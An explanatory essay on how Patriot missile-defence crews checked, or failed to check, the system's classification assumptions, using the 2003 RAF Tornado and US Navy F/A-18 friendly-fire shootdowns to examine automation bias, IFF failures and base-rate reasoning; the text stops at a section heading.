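# How operators check, or fail to check, whether an automated system's assumptions fit the situation they face

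## What a threat-recognition system assumes and what its operator must check

A threat-recognition system combines sensors and software to pick out possible attackers and label them for the people who decide whether to shoot. Air-defence batteries, warships and missile-warning centres all depend on such systems. They are decision aids that sort, label or recommend while a person decides or can still intervene. Militaries use them because attackers come fast and may come in large numbers, and nobody can tell from raw radar echoes, in the seconds available, which of thirty moving dots is a missile.

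The builders of a decision aid have to assume some things, such as what an attack looks like, how many friendly aircraft will be nearby and which radios will work. The system's output depends on these design assumptions. If they fail, the output can look the same as before, and the operator may be the only person able to notice. An assumption check is the operator's test of whether the assumptions hold now. Skipping it can lead to friendly fire (a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces) or civilian deaths. Too much doubt can also lead to deaths, because the operator may dismiss a real missile as a false alarm.

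The Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, is a good example of the problem because the Army has published much of its doctrine and because, in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had labelled as a missile.

### From radar contact to firing decision

The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence lists the steps of an engagement: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, assess. When a Patriot battery's radar registers an echo from an approaching contact, the crew has only an object of possible military interest, and even that assumes the echo came from an object. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in air defence, describes an apparent ballistic missile on Patriot screens in 2003 that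 turned out to be radar interference. The computer joins successive echoes into a track, which is the moving object as the system follows and displays it, and uses the track to calculate speed, height and course.

After detecting an aircraft, the crew needs to know whose it is. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio question to an aircraft and its automatic reply. The Army manual *FM 44-46* describes an interrogator that gives its results as sounds. A correct reply in Mode 4, a secure military mode, produces two short beeps and means a friend. Without one, the set switches to Mode 3, where a reply produces a single longer tone and means a possible friend. A wrong reply or no reply produces a string of short beeps, which mean "unknown", not "enemy". A hostile bomber, a friendly jet with a dead transponder and a friendly jet with yesterday's codes could all fail to reply, so anyone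 who treats the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility is assuming that the equipment works at both ends. The operator can check one end by pressing the switch and listening for a tone. If there is none, the IFF set itself may be defective.

When IFF doesn't identify an aircraft, crews can judge it by how it behaves. *JP 3-01*, the American joint doctrine on air and missile threats, calls this procedural identification (in the edition before that of April 2023). An aircraft that keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times counts as friendly, while one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. This works as long as every friendly pilot knows the current rules and can follow them, but a pilot with a damaged aircraft and a broken radio may not.

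The software also classifies the track, giving it a label such as "aircraft" or "cruise missile". It does this with threat profiles, the patterns of speed, height, course and signals by which a system or crew recognises a kind of attacker. A profile for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions, would naturally describe something descending fast towards the radar. The builders assume that such missiles will fit this profile and that little else will, but a jet descending quickly towards a runway behind the battery could also fit it.

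How often that matters depends on the mix of missiles and aircraft in the sky. Kelsey Atherton's *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, published by Brookings, cites an official count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. The Army had sent its batteries expecting heavy missile fire. Suppose, for illustration, that the software labels every real missile correctly and mislabels one sortie in 10,000 as a missile. It would produce nine true missile labels and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. With 900 missiles and 4,100 sorties, the same software would get only about one missile label in 2,200 wrong. A missile label therefore deserves much less trust in the first case, even though the software's rules are the same in both.

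A battery also relies on information from other units. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, an Army handbook chapter from 2000, a battery's only digital data link ran within its own Patriot battalion, whose control centre could exchange data with higher headquarters or with the Air Force. When such a link goes down, the battery's own radar tracks stay on the screen, but the crew loses what other units know about them. Under *JP 3-01*, a unit that loses all communications takes full responsibility for its own engagements, within its existing orders. So the crew can have the most discretion when it has the least information. That may be unavoidable, since a battery would otherwise be unable to defend itself once its communications were cut, but it makes whether the link is working one of the more important things for the crew to know.

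Threat evaluation estimates what the object is heading for and when it will arrive. Rules of engagement, the orders that state when a unit may fire, determine how certain the crew must be. *JP 3-01* allows commanders to accept weaker identification, and more risk of friendly fire, when many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once and even one getting through could be catastrophic. Accepting that risk is defensible if the mass attack is really happening, which is itself an assumption.

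### Watching a machine that is usually right

The operator's final task depends on the mode. Once a target is labelled hostile, the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if a crew member authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a crew member stops it. A distracted operator can therefore let a real attacker through in semi-automatic mode, and in automatic mode can fail to stop the system from killing a friendly pilot it has mislabelled.

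In supervisory control, a person watches an automated process and intervenes when needed, as when a crew member lets the computer sort forty tracks and steps in over one of them. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator altogether. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at step six the operator has a limited time to veto. Patriot's two modes roughly match these steps, but the jobs they create differ more than a one-step gap suggests. Even motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, and an Army general whom Hawley quotes described the air-defence version as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

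Hawley and colleagues argue that if engineers could specify the task completely, a computer would do it faster and more reliably, and a human would add little. People are useful where the situation is ambiguous. They are meant to compensate for brittleness, a system's tendency to fail abruptly in cases its builders did not foresee. For example, software that sorts ordinary aircraft and missiles almost perfectly may give a high-confidence "missile" label to an aircraft on an unusual descent. Hawley adds that crews can be brittle too. Rote drills produce operators who are fluent in the cases they have practised but lost in unfamiliar ones, which are the cases the Army put them at the console to handle.

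Operators can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's output without the checking it needs, as when a crew member approves a launch because the screen recommends it and never looks at the track's height. Algorithm aversion means rejecting output that should be followed, as when a crew that has sat through a week of false alarms holds fire on a real missile. Patriot's history has made automation bias more notorious, but algorithm aversion is also a practical concern. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments in which trust was slow to recover after automation failed, and Hawley later warned that operators who supervise too tightly during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed. Telling crews to be more sceptical across the board would exchange one error for the other, so they need to know when scepticism is warranted.

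### Three different doubts

An operator who distrusts what is on the screen may be asking any of three questions, and different evidence answers each of them.

To check whether the system has labelled an object correctly, the operator needs information that the classification rules did not already use. Rechecking the speed and course that produced the label "missile" will mostly produce the same label. An IFF reply, a call to a neighbouring unit or a flight plan can overturn it. Each of these checks concerns a single track and gives a fairly definite answer, if it gives one at all.

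An operator must check that the system is in the mode they think it is. Hawley reports that in 2003 a Patriot director ordered launchers to "ready" as a precaution, either not knowing or not remembering that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which ready launchers would fire. The mode is a matter of fact, so designers can show it on a display.

The label that a Patriot system gives a track also helps determine how much human scrutiny the track receives. After the losses of 2003, as Brookings recounts, the Army allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, with a person deciding whether and when to fire. Crews may choose the mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically use automatic mode, with good reason, because ballistic missiles leave very little time. The system may therefore fire without a human decision on an aircraft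 that it has mislabeled as an anti-radiation missile, even though such an aircraft needs human review more than a correctly labeled one does.

The hardest of the three questions to answer from a console is whether the classification rules are valid in this place. The screen shows a classification, such as "anti-radiation missile", without the conditions it depends on, such as few friendly jets descending steeply in the area. Operators can't identify the missing condition from a single track either, because they would need to see the pattern across hundreds of tracks and know how the builders wrote the rules.

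Patriot's automatic mode itself uses rules designed for a different setting. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s built to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. Few friendly craft fly there, and the tolerance for mistakes is high in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and allied jets. Hawley judges that the Army never fully grasped this difference, and crew members could not have learned of it from a Patriot display.

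Often someone knows that the rules have a weak spot, but the operator does not. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit Patriot to its crews, found that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying tracks before the 2003 war. This information was never included in operator training or procedures, and crews worked in a culture of "trusting the system without question". Even an alert, conscientious operator could have had no particular reason to doubt a missile label more than any other.

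Crews need to know whether the rules suit the place because they don't have time to verify every label independently. They have to choose which labels to verify, and they can only choose well if they know where the rules are weak. Better displays would help with part of this. A screen can show that a data link is down, or how many friendly aircraft are within range. It is harder for a screen to show whether a threat profile written for one kind of war still separates missiles from aircraft in another. Hawley and colleagues say that a human monitor must know what correct system behaviour looks like, and that this takes considerable expertise as well as displays suited to supervision.

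### What a check is worth when the clock is running

A check is worth making only if it can finish and change the decision before the last moment to fire. That moment depends partly on what the U.S. Army manual calls the keep-out range, the horizontal distance from a defended place at which a successful interception still prevents the attacker's weapon from having its intended effect.

Suppose an object flies straight at the defended place at speed *v*, and the radar detects it at distance *R*. The keep-out range is *K*, and the interceptor leaves from beside the defended place at average speed *u*. The object needs (*R* − *K*)/*v* seconds to reach the keep-out range, and the interceptor needs *K*/*u* seconds to meet it there. The time between detection and the last useful launch is therefore

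*T* = (*R* − *K*)/*v* − *K*/*u*.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a radar detects targets at 70 kilometres, the crew must intercept them at least 10 kilometres away, and the interceptor averages one kilometre per second. If the target is a missile that also travels one kilometre per second, the crew must launch within 50 seconds of detection. If it is a jet at a quarter of that speed, they have 230 seconds. Forming a track, deciding and launching use up part of that time. An IFF query takes a couple of seconds and fits easily in both cases. A radio call that takes a minute to bring an answer is useful against the jet but too slow for the missile. Even when there is time for the call, it only uses up seconds if the operator would fire whatever headquarters replied. Patriot crews have a little more time to check because they can abort an interceptor in flight.

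*K* depends on what the object is. A bomb, a cruise missile and an anti-radiation missile do their damage from different distances, and a friendly jet sets no deadline. An operator who accepts the label "anti-radiation missile" also accepts its deadline, which rules out slower checks that might have shown the label was wrong. *T* also rests on the assumption that holding fire is intolerable, and whether it is depends on what could be lost. A battery that can switch off its radar or take the hit without loss of life has more time than one guarding a city.

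None of these windows is long enough for a crew to find out whether the classification rules suit the place. Someone must work that out before the track appears, by comparing many tracks with what the builders expected and probably by talking to someone who has read the test reports. The crew can then use the answer in 50 seconds.

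## The Patriot battery that shot down an RAF Tornado in March 2003

At 2.48 am Kuwait time on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot crew fired at what its screen showed as an anti-radiation missile and destroyed a British Tornado jet returning from a raid on Baghdad. The pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, died instantly. The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a short summary of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings. The board had the jet's data recorder and wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses, so it could trace the engagement from both the aircraft's side and the battery's.

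### A descent towards the runway

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair heading for Ali Al Salem air base. Its crew did the usual checks on returning to Kuwaiti airspace and noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions. The pilot then began to descend, from 23,000 feet according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). McCarthy's master's thesis about the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), describes the manoeuvre as a combat landing, in which a jet stays high until it is close to the base and then dives towards the runway.

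The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado started to descend, its track met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming directly at the battery. An IFF query brought no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire on such a missile in self-defence, and it fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, just after it began to descend. The aviation news site FlightGlobal put the distance from the battery at about 25 kilometres.

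The crew could fire because the system had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that Patriot had no air-defence role in this war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. If the system had labelled the Tornado an unknown aircraft, shooting at it would not have been the battery's job.

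The Tornado's IFF set had probably lost power. Ground crew tested its encrypted Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) adds that radar units tracking the raid later reported no working IFF from the jet once it was airborne. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times, but switches show only which settings the crew has selected, and some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. The RAF had a procedure for flying home with a failed IFF set, but the crew could use it only if they knew the set had failed. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for every aircraft to complete a live query and reply with a control authority after take-off, which tests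 whether the set is responding.

### Criteria for every missile in the world

A silent IFF set would by itself only have left the Tornado unidentified. The Patriot system classified it as a missile because the criteria in its computer covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were, in the board's words, "very broad". A threat profile based on speed, height and angle of descent can be narrow if it covers a single known missile. To cover every type on the world market, it has to include fast and slow missiles and both steep and shallow dives, so it also takes in more of the flying that ordinary jets do. The profile can therefore be too broad even when the data on each missile are accurate. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that "many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria".

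The board thought that the criteria should have been "much tauter" and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Wide criteria are a reasonable factory setting, since the Army sends Patriot to many countries and the builders can't know what it will meet in each. Narrowing them also carries a risk, because if intelligence officers have missed a weapon that Iraq bought quietly, narrow criteria may let it through to the radar. Somebody therefore has to decide how wide the criteria should be for each war, and apparently nobody did so for this one. McCarthy argues that battalion headquarters could have passed narrower criteria to the battery by voice, and that the crew could have typed them in. If so, there was time, since UPI reports that the battery had reached Kuwait about a month before the shootdown.

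The rules of engagement did not make up for the loose classification criteria. They let the crew fire on a track that the computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile, and they required little evidence beyond what the computer had already used. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without a working IFF set. This gap is serious because such an aircraft most needs other protection.

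Training had a similar effect. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. An operator who has never seen the system mislabel an aircraft as a missile in training has little idea what that looks like or what to do about it. Earlier exercises had produced material for such training. In *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Boese quotes a US military spokesperson as saying that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000, and that an exercise in April 2002 produced more simulated engagements of friendly forces.

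Accounts of the crew's training differ. The board called the crew "fully trained", while FlightGlobal called it newly trained. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reported that a British coroner had found its training inadequate. All three descriptions can be true if the crew had met all the Army's requirements but those requirements omitted training it needed. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American investigation found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline. The coroner called the deaths "entirely avoidable", which is compatible with that finding because most of the chances to avoid them came before the crew sat down at the console.

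### What the crew could still have checked

The board lists "autonomous" operation of the battery among the contributory factors, meaning that the battery was working without its normal connections to headquarters. The computer did not fire by itself; according to the Ministry of Defence summary, the crew had to decide whether to engage, and they launched the missile. The Brookings article on military AI also lists autonomous operation among the causes, but it does so while discussing automated weapons, so a reader could easily think the term means that the computer fired by itself. Sending the battery its radios would not have settled the separate question of how much the crew left to the software.

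The radios were missing because the battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. They could therefore make only a few checks, and some were much more useful than others.

The crew did make the obvious check. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, the battery sent the track another Mode 4 query before firing. A correct reply would have identified the aircraft as friendly, but silence added almost no evidence, even if it felt like confirmation, because the computer had already used the lack of a reply as one of its signs of a missile. According to the board, a Mode 4 reply would have prevented that classification.

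The battery could not query the Tornado in Mode 1, the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, because it had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board suspected that the missing links to headquarters had made the codes hard to get, and it counted the lack of codes as a contributory factor. McCarthy points out that the crew could have obtained them from another source and entered them by hand. It is doubtful that the codes would have saved this aircraft. They would have helped only if the fault was confined to Mode 4, since a power failure across the whole IFF set would have disabled Mode 1 as well. They would still have been a useful safeguard for other jets with other faults.

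A call to headquarters might have produced better evidence. ZG710 was keeping to the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, and The Cove adds that the other Tornado of the pair had a working IFF set. An anti-radiation missile would be unlikely to follow a friendly base's landing procedure alongside a friendly jet, so this information would have given the crew reason to doubt the classification. The board thought that a crew with this information would probably have recognised ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set. McCarthy doubts that the crew could have got an answer through the relay in time. That seems right for a call made when the symbol appeared, but a call an hour earlier, to ask which aircraft were due back and by what route, would have left time for an answer.

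Some of the information the crew needed could have been marked on a paper map, since the units around a large air base know where it is and that jets descend towards it. The crew was not alone in failing to connect the battery with this air traffic. The people who wrote the return procedures had not taken account of the Patriot batteries or the likely arcs of their missiles, and the coroner criticised the siting of the battery so close to a busy flight path. The Defense Science Board later called for safe return corridors, which would make an aircraft's position count as evidence that it is friendly even when its IFF set is not working.

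The easiest check was to wait. The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. A jet coming in to land has to level off and line up with the runway, while a missile homing on a radar keeps heading for the radar, so a few more seconds of flight would tend to separate them and give the computer new evidence. Waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, since each second brings it closer and may remove the chance of a second shot, which is a fair argument for a doctrine of engaging early. The crew could in principle have fired and then aborted the interceptor in flight, but the Tornado was still near the start of its descent when the interceptor arrived, so the interceptor's flight probably ended too early for the change to show.

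### How long the crew had

Published accounts differ widely on how much time the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute to decide whether to engage. FlightGlobal says they had less than a minute, while monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley, in the 2007 Army Research Laboratory review, says they had less than ten seconds. The Cove reports that three minutes passed between the jet's classification and its destruction.

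The three-minute period covers the most, including everything the crew did before launch and the interceptor's flight. It is still hard to reconcile with a rapid dive. If the Tornado descended from 23,000 feet to about 18,000 in that time, it lost about 1,700 feet a minute, an ordinary rate for an airliner.

The one minute may run from the symbol's appearance to the last useful moment to fire at a missile. The Times instead describes a minute as the Tornado's flying time to the battery, 16 miles away, but that implies a speed of about 960 miles an hour, which is supersonic and unlikely for a jet coming in to land. Hawley's ten seconds appear in a passage on how quickly a new command centre would have to work. They may cover only the final decision whether to fire, after the computer had classified the track and the IFF query had failed. They may also be the time the crew took rather than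 the time it had. Neither document defines when its interval starts and ends, so nobody can reconcile the two figures with confidence.

The difference affects how to judge the crew, because a minute was long enough to watch the track for a while and perhaps try the relay, while ten seconds was long enough for another IFF query and a look at the speed and height. Either deadline was based on the label that the crew needed to check.

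### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software "seemed to be a poor match" to the war. The protocol was largely automatic and the operators had learned to trust the software, as heavy missile attacks would require. The batteries instead faced the nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties (41,404 by the air commander's official count, according to Dudney (2003), in *The Gulf War II Air Campaign, by the Numbers*). The board called the missile defence itself a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles did any damage. Trusting the software worked well against ballistic missiles, but they were a tiny fraction of what was in the sky.

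A formula makes the earlier illustration general. Let *M* be the number of enemy missiles, *S* the number of friendly sorties, and *e* the fraction of sorties that the system mislabels as missiles. If it flags every real missile, the share of its missile alarms that are real is

*M* / (*M* + *eS*).

With 9 missiles (*M*) and 41,000 friendly sorties (*S*), mislabelling one sortie in 10,000 means that about 69% of alarms are real. If the classifier mislabels one in 1,000, it is still right about 99.9% of friendly flights, but it raises 41 false alarms and only 18% of all alarms are real. Real and false alarms are equally common when the error rate *e* is *M*/*S*, or about one in 4,600. At any higher error rate, an alarm is more likely to be caused by a friendly aircraft than by a missile.

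These error rates are invented, and neither the British summary nor the American one gives a count of false labels. The number of missiles is also open to argument. Boese reports that Iraq fired six more ballistic missiles, which the batteries left alone because they were going to land harmlessly. Including those raises the two results to about 79% and 27%, which barely changes the conclusion.

An error rate of this size could arise without any dramatic failure. A friendly jet would be labelled a missile only if it failed to send a Mode 4 reply and also flew like a missile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one sortie in 100 has a silent IFF set and that one in 100 of those descends towards a battery in a way that fits the missile profile. That makes one false label in 10,000 sorties. If IFF fails on one sortie in ten, the rate rises to one in 1,000 with no change to the classification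 software. The reliability of the missile label therefore depended on how well other services and other countries' air forces maintained their transponders, which a Patriot crew had no way to see. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many earlier training exercises, and was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

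Each jet could also pass within view of several batteries, any of which could mislabel it. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the panel estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, nine of them against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed the Tornado and, in April, a US Navy F/A-18.

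The odds must have looked quite different to the battery's crew. FlightGlobal reports that the battery had successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before, so in the crew's recent experience a missile symbol had meant a real missile.

### Whether there were any anti-radiation missiles

That experience concerned ballistic missiles, as did all nine of the successful engagements. The Patriot system labelled the Tornado an "anti-radiation missile", and the odds that such a label is correct depend on how many anti-radiation missiles Iraq fired. It seems to have fired none. A spokesperson for US Central Command, which ran the war, listed for Boese what Iraq had launched at coalition forces and Kuwait: Ababil-100 and al Samoud missiles, FROG rockets and one cruise missile. The Times reported that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war. Aircraft normally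 launch such missiles, and the military newspaper Stars and Stripes reported that none of Saddam Hussein's planes left the ground. FlightGlobal reports that an American F-16 did fire on a Patriot radar on 25 March, after a Patriot battery had targeted the jet, but that was also friendly fire.

With *M* = 0, the formula gives zero however small the error rate is. On this evidence, every alarm for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was false. Better classification software could only have made such alarms rarer.

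The crew could not have known this on the third day of the air campaign. The Cove notes that Iraq's ability to send up manned aircraft was still unknown, and a commander who had told batteries to ignore the threat altogether would have risked their crews' lives. But the crew only needed to know whether any Iraqi aircraft was in the air that night. If none was, the symbol on the screen was very probably wrong. UPI's account of the inquiry likewise says the battery had no Iraq-specific data showing that such an attack was unlikely when no Iraqi aircraft were flying.

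The coalition had radar aircraft and ships monitoring the sky, but the Defense Science Board found that the links and software for sharing what they detected were "simply not there". Even without them, an hourly voice message from headquarters that no Iraqi aircraft had taken off would have given the crew reason, in advance, to doubt every anti-radiation-missile symbol.

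## The F/A-18 shootdown of April 2003 and the retraining of Patriot crews

Just after midnight on 2 April 2003, ten days after the Tornado loss, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq as it returned to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Some Patriot units had by then adopted a precaution against shooting down friendly aircraft, and this precaution helped cause the launch.

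### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before each launch, but they did not want to give up automatic mode. According to Hawley, who led the Army's later study of the losses, they compromised by keeping batteries in automatic mode with their launchers on standby. The computer kept classifying tracks but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

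Bringing a launcher to "ready" still prepared it to fire, but in automatic mode it now also authorized the launcher to fire at anything the computer had already labelled a missile. When a ballistic missile track appeared on 2 April, the tactical director at battalion headquarters told his batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

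In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have been a sensible precaution. Under the standby scheme, directors could take a second look only if they remembered, under pressure, to do so before giving the order. The Army later replaced the scheme with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Under Weapon Safe, an operator must explicitly agree to engage a track, so readying the launchers no longer counts as agreeing to shoot.

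According to Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference had produced the track, and there was no missile. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker to find the target at the end of its flight. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found White's jet instead. The design assumes that whatever the seeker finds is the object the ground radar was tracking. That assumption is reasonable when the radar is tracking a real object, but an interceptor fired at a false track flies to a point where there is no target and may home on any aircraft nearby.

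The crew's screens then showed that the target had been destroyed, and the crew celebrated, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown. The crew had shot down a friendly aircraft, but their screens gave the same feedback as they would have for a success.

Patriots had also reacted to false targets in the 1991 Gulf War, though no one died as a result. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, this began on 18 January 1991, two days before the first real ballistic missile attack on the theatre. One wartime Army document listed a Scud as intercepted on that day. If the Army counts some false alarms as kills, its confidence in the system will grow partly because of the system's errors.

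### A false track or a mislabelled jet

Published accounts differ on what the symbol on the screen represented. Riggs's unnamed sources told him it was White's jet, displayed as a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a US Central Command summary in which operators also mistook the plane for a missile. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the jet, and his 2017 account is the only one in which the seeker found it by chance. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the disagreement may never be settled.

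Central Command also wrote in its summary that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, whereas Hawley and Riggs both describe an order to prepare the launchers, which set off an automatic launch. Their version is more specific and explains how a cautious officer could have fired by accident. Central Command may simply have condensed these events in its summary.

The check that could have saved White depends on whether the track was his jet or interference. Patriot operators could open a display tab that showed whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. If the track was the jet, the tab would probably have exposed the error within seconds. If it was interference, the computer would have calculated the speed from false echoes and might well have shown a missile's speed. The crew would then have needed evidence from outside the Patriot system, such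 as whether a satellite had detected a launch. The false targets of January 1991 had appeared without a satellite warning.

The missiles launched before anyone checked the target's speed. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery had more time. Its screen had first shown the other F/A-18 of the pair as an unknown, then as a missile. Riggs's sources say that the battery's officers delayed, despite orders to launch, to examine the flight data. They did not fire. This suggests that a crew with enough time could check the speed. It also gives some support to the view that the system was mislabelling real jets that night.

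Agreement between units made the mistake harder to catch. Two batteries and the command centre all had a missile on their screens, and Central Command found that this made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. Their agreement was weaker evidence of a missile if the same fault could have misled them all.

The war involved nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties. Suppose two batteries observe every sortie, and each wrongly shows one in 1,000 as a missile. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same aircraft about once in a million sorties, and more than 99% of the missiles they agree on will be real. But if each error by one battery has an even chance of being shared by the other, they will agree on about 20 false missiles during the war, and only about 30% of the missiles they agree on will be real.

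The numbers are invented, but shared errors were likely because the batteries used similar equipment and scanned the same airspace, and the command centre relied on them for its radar data. John Pike, a defence analyst whom Riggs interviewed, thought the overlapping reports from many radars were confusing the computers.

The crews knew about false tracks. Riggs reports hundreds during the war, and even with just 200, the nine missiles that Patriot engaged would have accounted for only about 4% of all missile tracks. Operators must therefore have dismissed nearly all of the false tracks, presumably by learning what they looked like. According to his sources, the track of 2 April was unlike any the crew had seen before.

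Patriot crews had little help in learning about false tracks. A Patriot unit in Jordan had seen them before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report, nobody had passed the information to Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. A trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice.

The next day, the battery that had fired saw 15 tracks on its screen at once, all identified as ballistic missiles. It had lost contact with battalion headquarters and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. Holding fire was probably right, but a crew that distrusted the system might also have ignored a real attack.

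### Whether the director should have stopped the missile

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. The board thought he had enough evidence by then to do so. Hawley attributes the board's judgment to hindsight bias, which makes evidence seem clearer once the outcome is known. He thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

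Alpha Battery's restraint is the best argument for the board's position, since it shows that officers with similar training could question the same kind of symbol. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news story on Central Command's summary, also reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The summary did not specify which procedures, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this claim.

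The director had a harder task than Alpha's officers. He had not intended to fire, so he first had to realise that an interceptor was in the air. He then had to find a reason to doubt a track that two batteries had reported and that seemed to be heading for his own soldiers, all before the interceptor arrived. The standby scheme that had surprised him was at most ten days old. A fair test of the board's view would be to show other directors the same displays, without telling them the outcome, and count how many aborted, but the broken recorders made that impossible. On the surviving evidence, Hawley has the stronger argument about the abort, although the director could have checked the firing mode before he gave the order.

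The recommendation seems not to have been followed, since Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. White's widow blamed the manufacturer, Raytheon, and a Reuters story collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* reports that she sued the company in 2007.

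In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the weapons-testing expert Philip Coyle argued that crews who could not tell a missile from an aeroplane needed much more restrictive rules. Immediately after the shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to get authorisation. Hawley says that the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

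### An automatic mode inherited from Safeguard

Commanders had improvised with launcher switches because Patriot's automatic mode gave them few other options. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, in which the computer ran most of an engagement once operators had approved its start. That design was much better suited to intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where a miss could mean the loss of a city, than to Patriot's crowded lower airspace, where objects are harder to tell apart.

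Hawley mainly criticizes automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing. It had few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence an engagement without taking full control back from the computer. For instance, a system could compute an interception automatically but wait for a person to approve the target. Standby was an attempt to add such a point from outside.

Studies of Patriot that Hawley worked on between the late 1970s and its first fielding in January 1984 indicated that the automatic logic was too brittle for use against aircraft. The Army originally instructed units not to use it. The mode stayed in the system because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

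Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles. These move too fast for a person to control each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode for them in the 1991 war. According to the Department of Defense account, soldiers at first had no part in decisions to fire. After the system reported false targets, units changed to a manual mode in which operators decided whether to fire. The Army had thus found a workable remedy for the problem 12 years before White's death. But Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds left a stronger impression than the false alarms, and Hawley recounts that the Army came out of the war complacent and relied on automatic mode.

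In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this, but he says it had no effect. After the 2003 losses, a warrant officer from the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything". This is Hawley's own account and it favors him, so it calls for some caution, but the misclassifications that testers saw before the war support its substance.

### The Patriot Vigilance project

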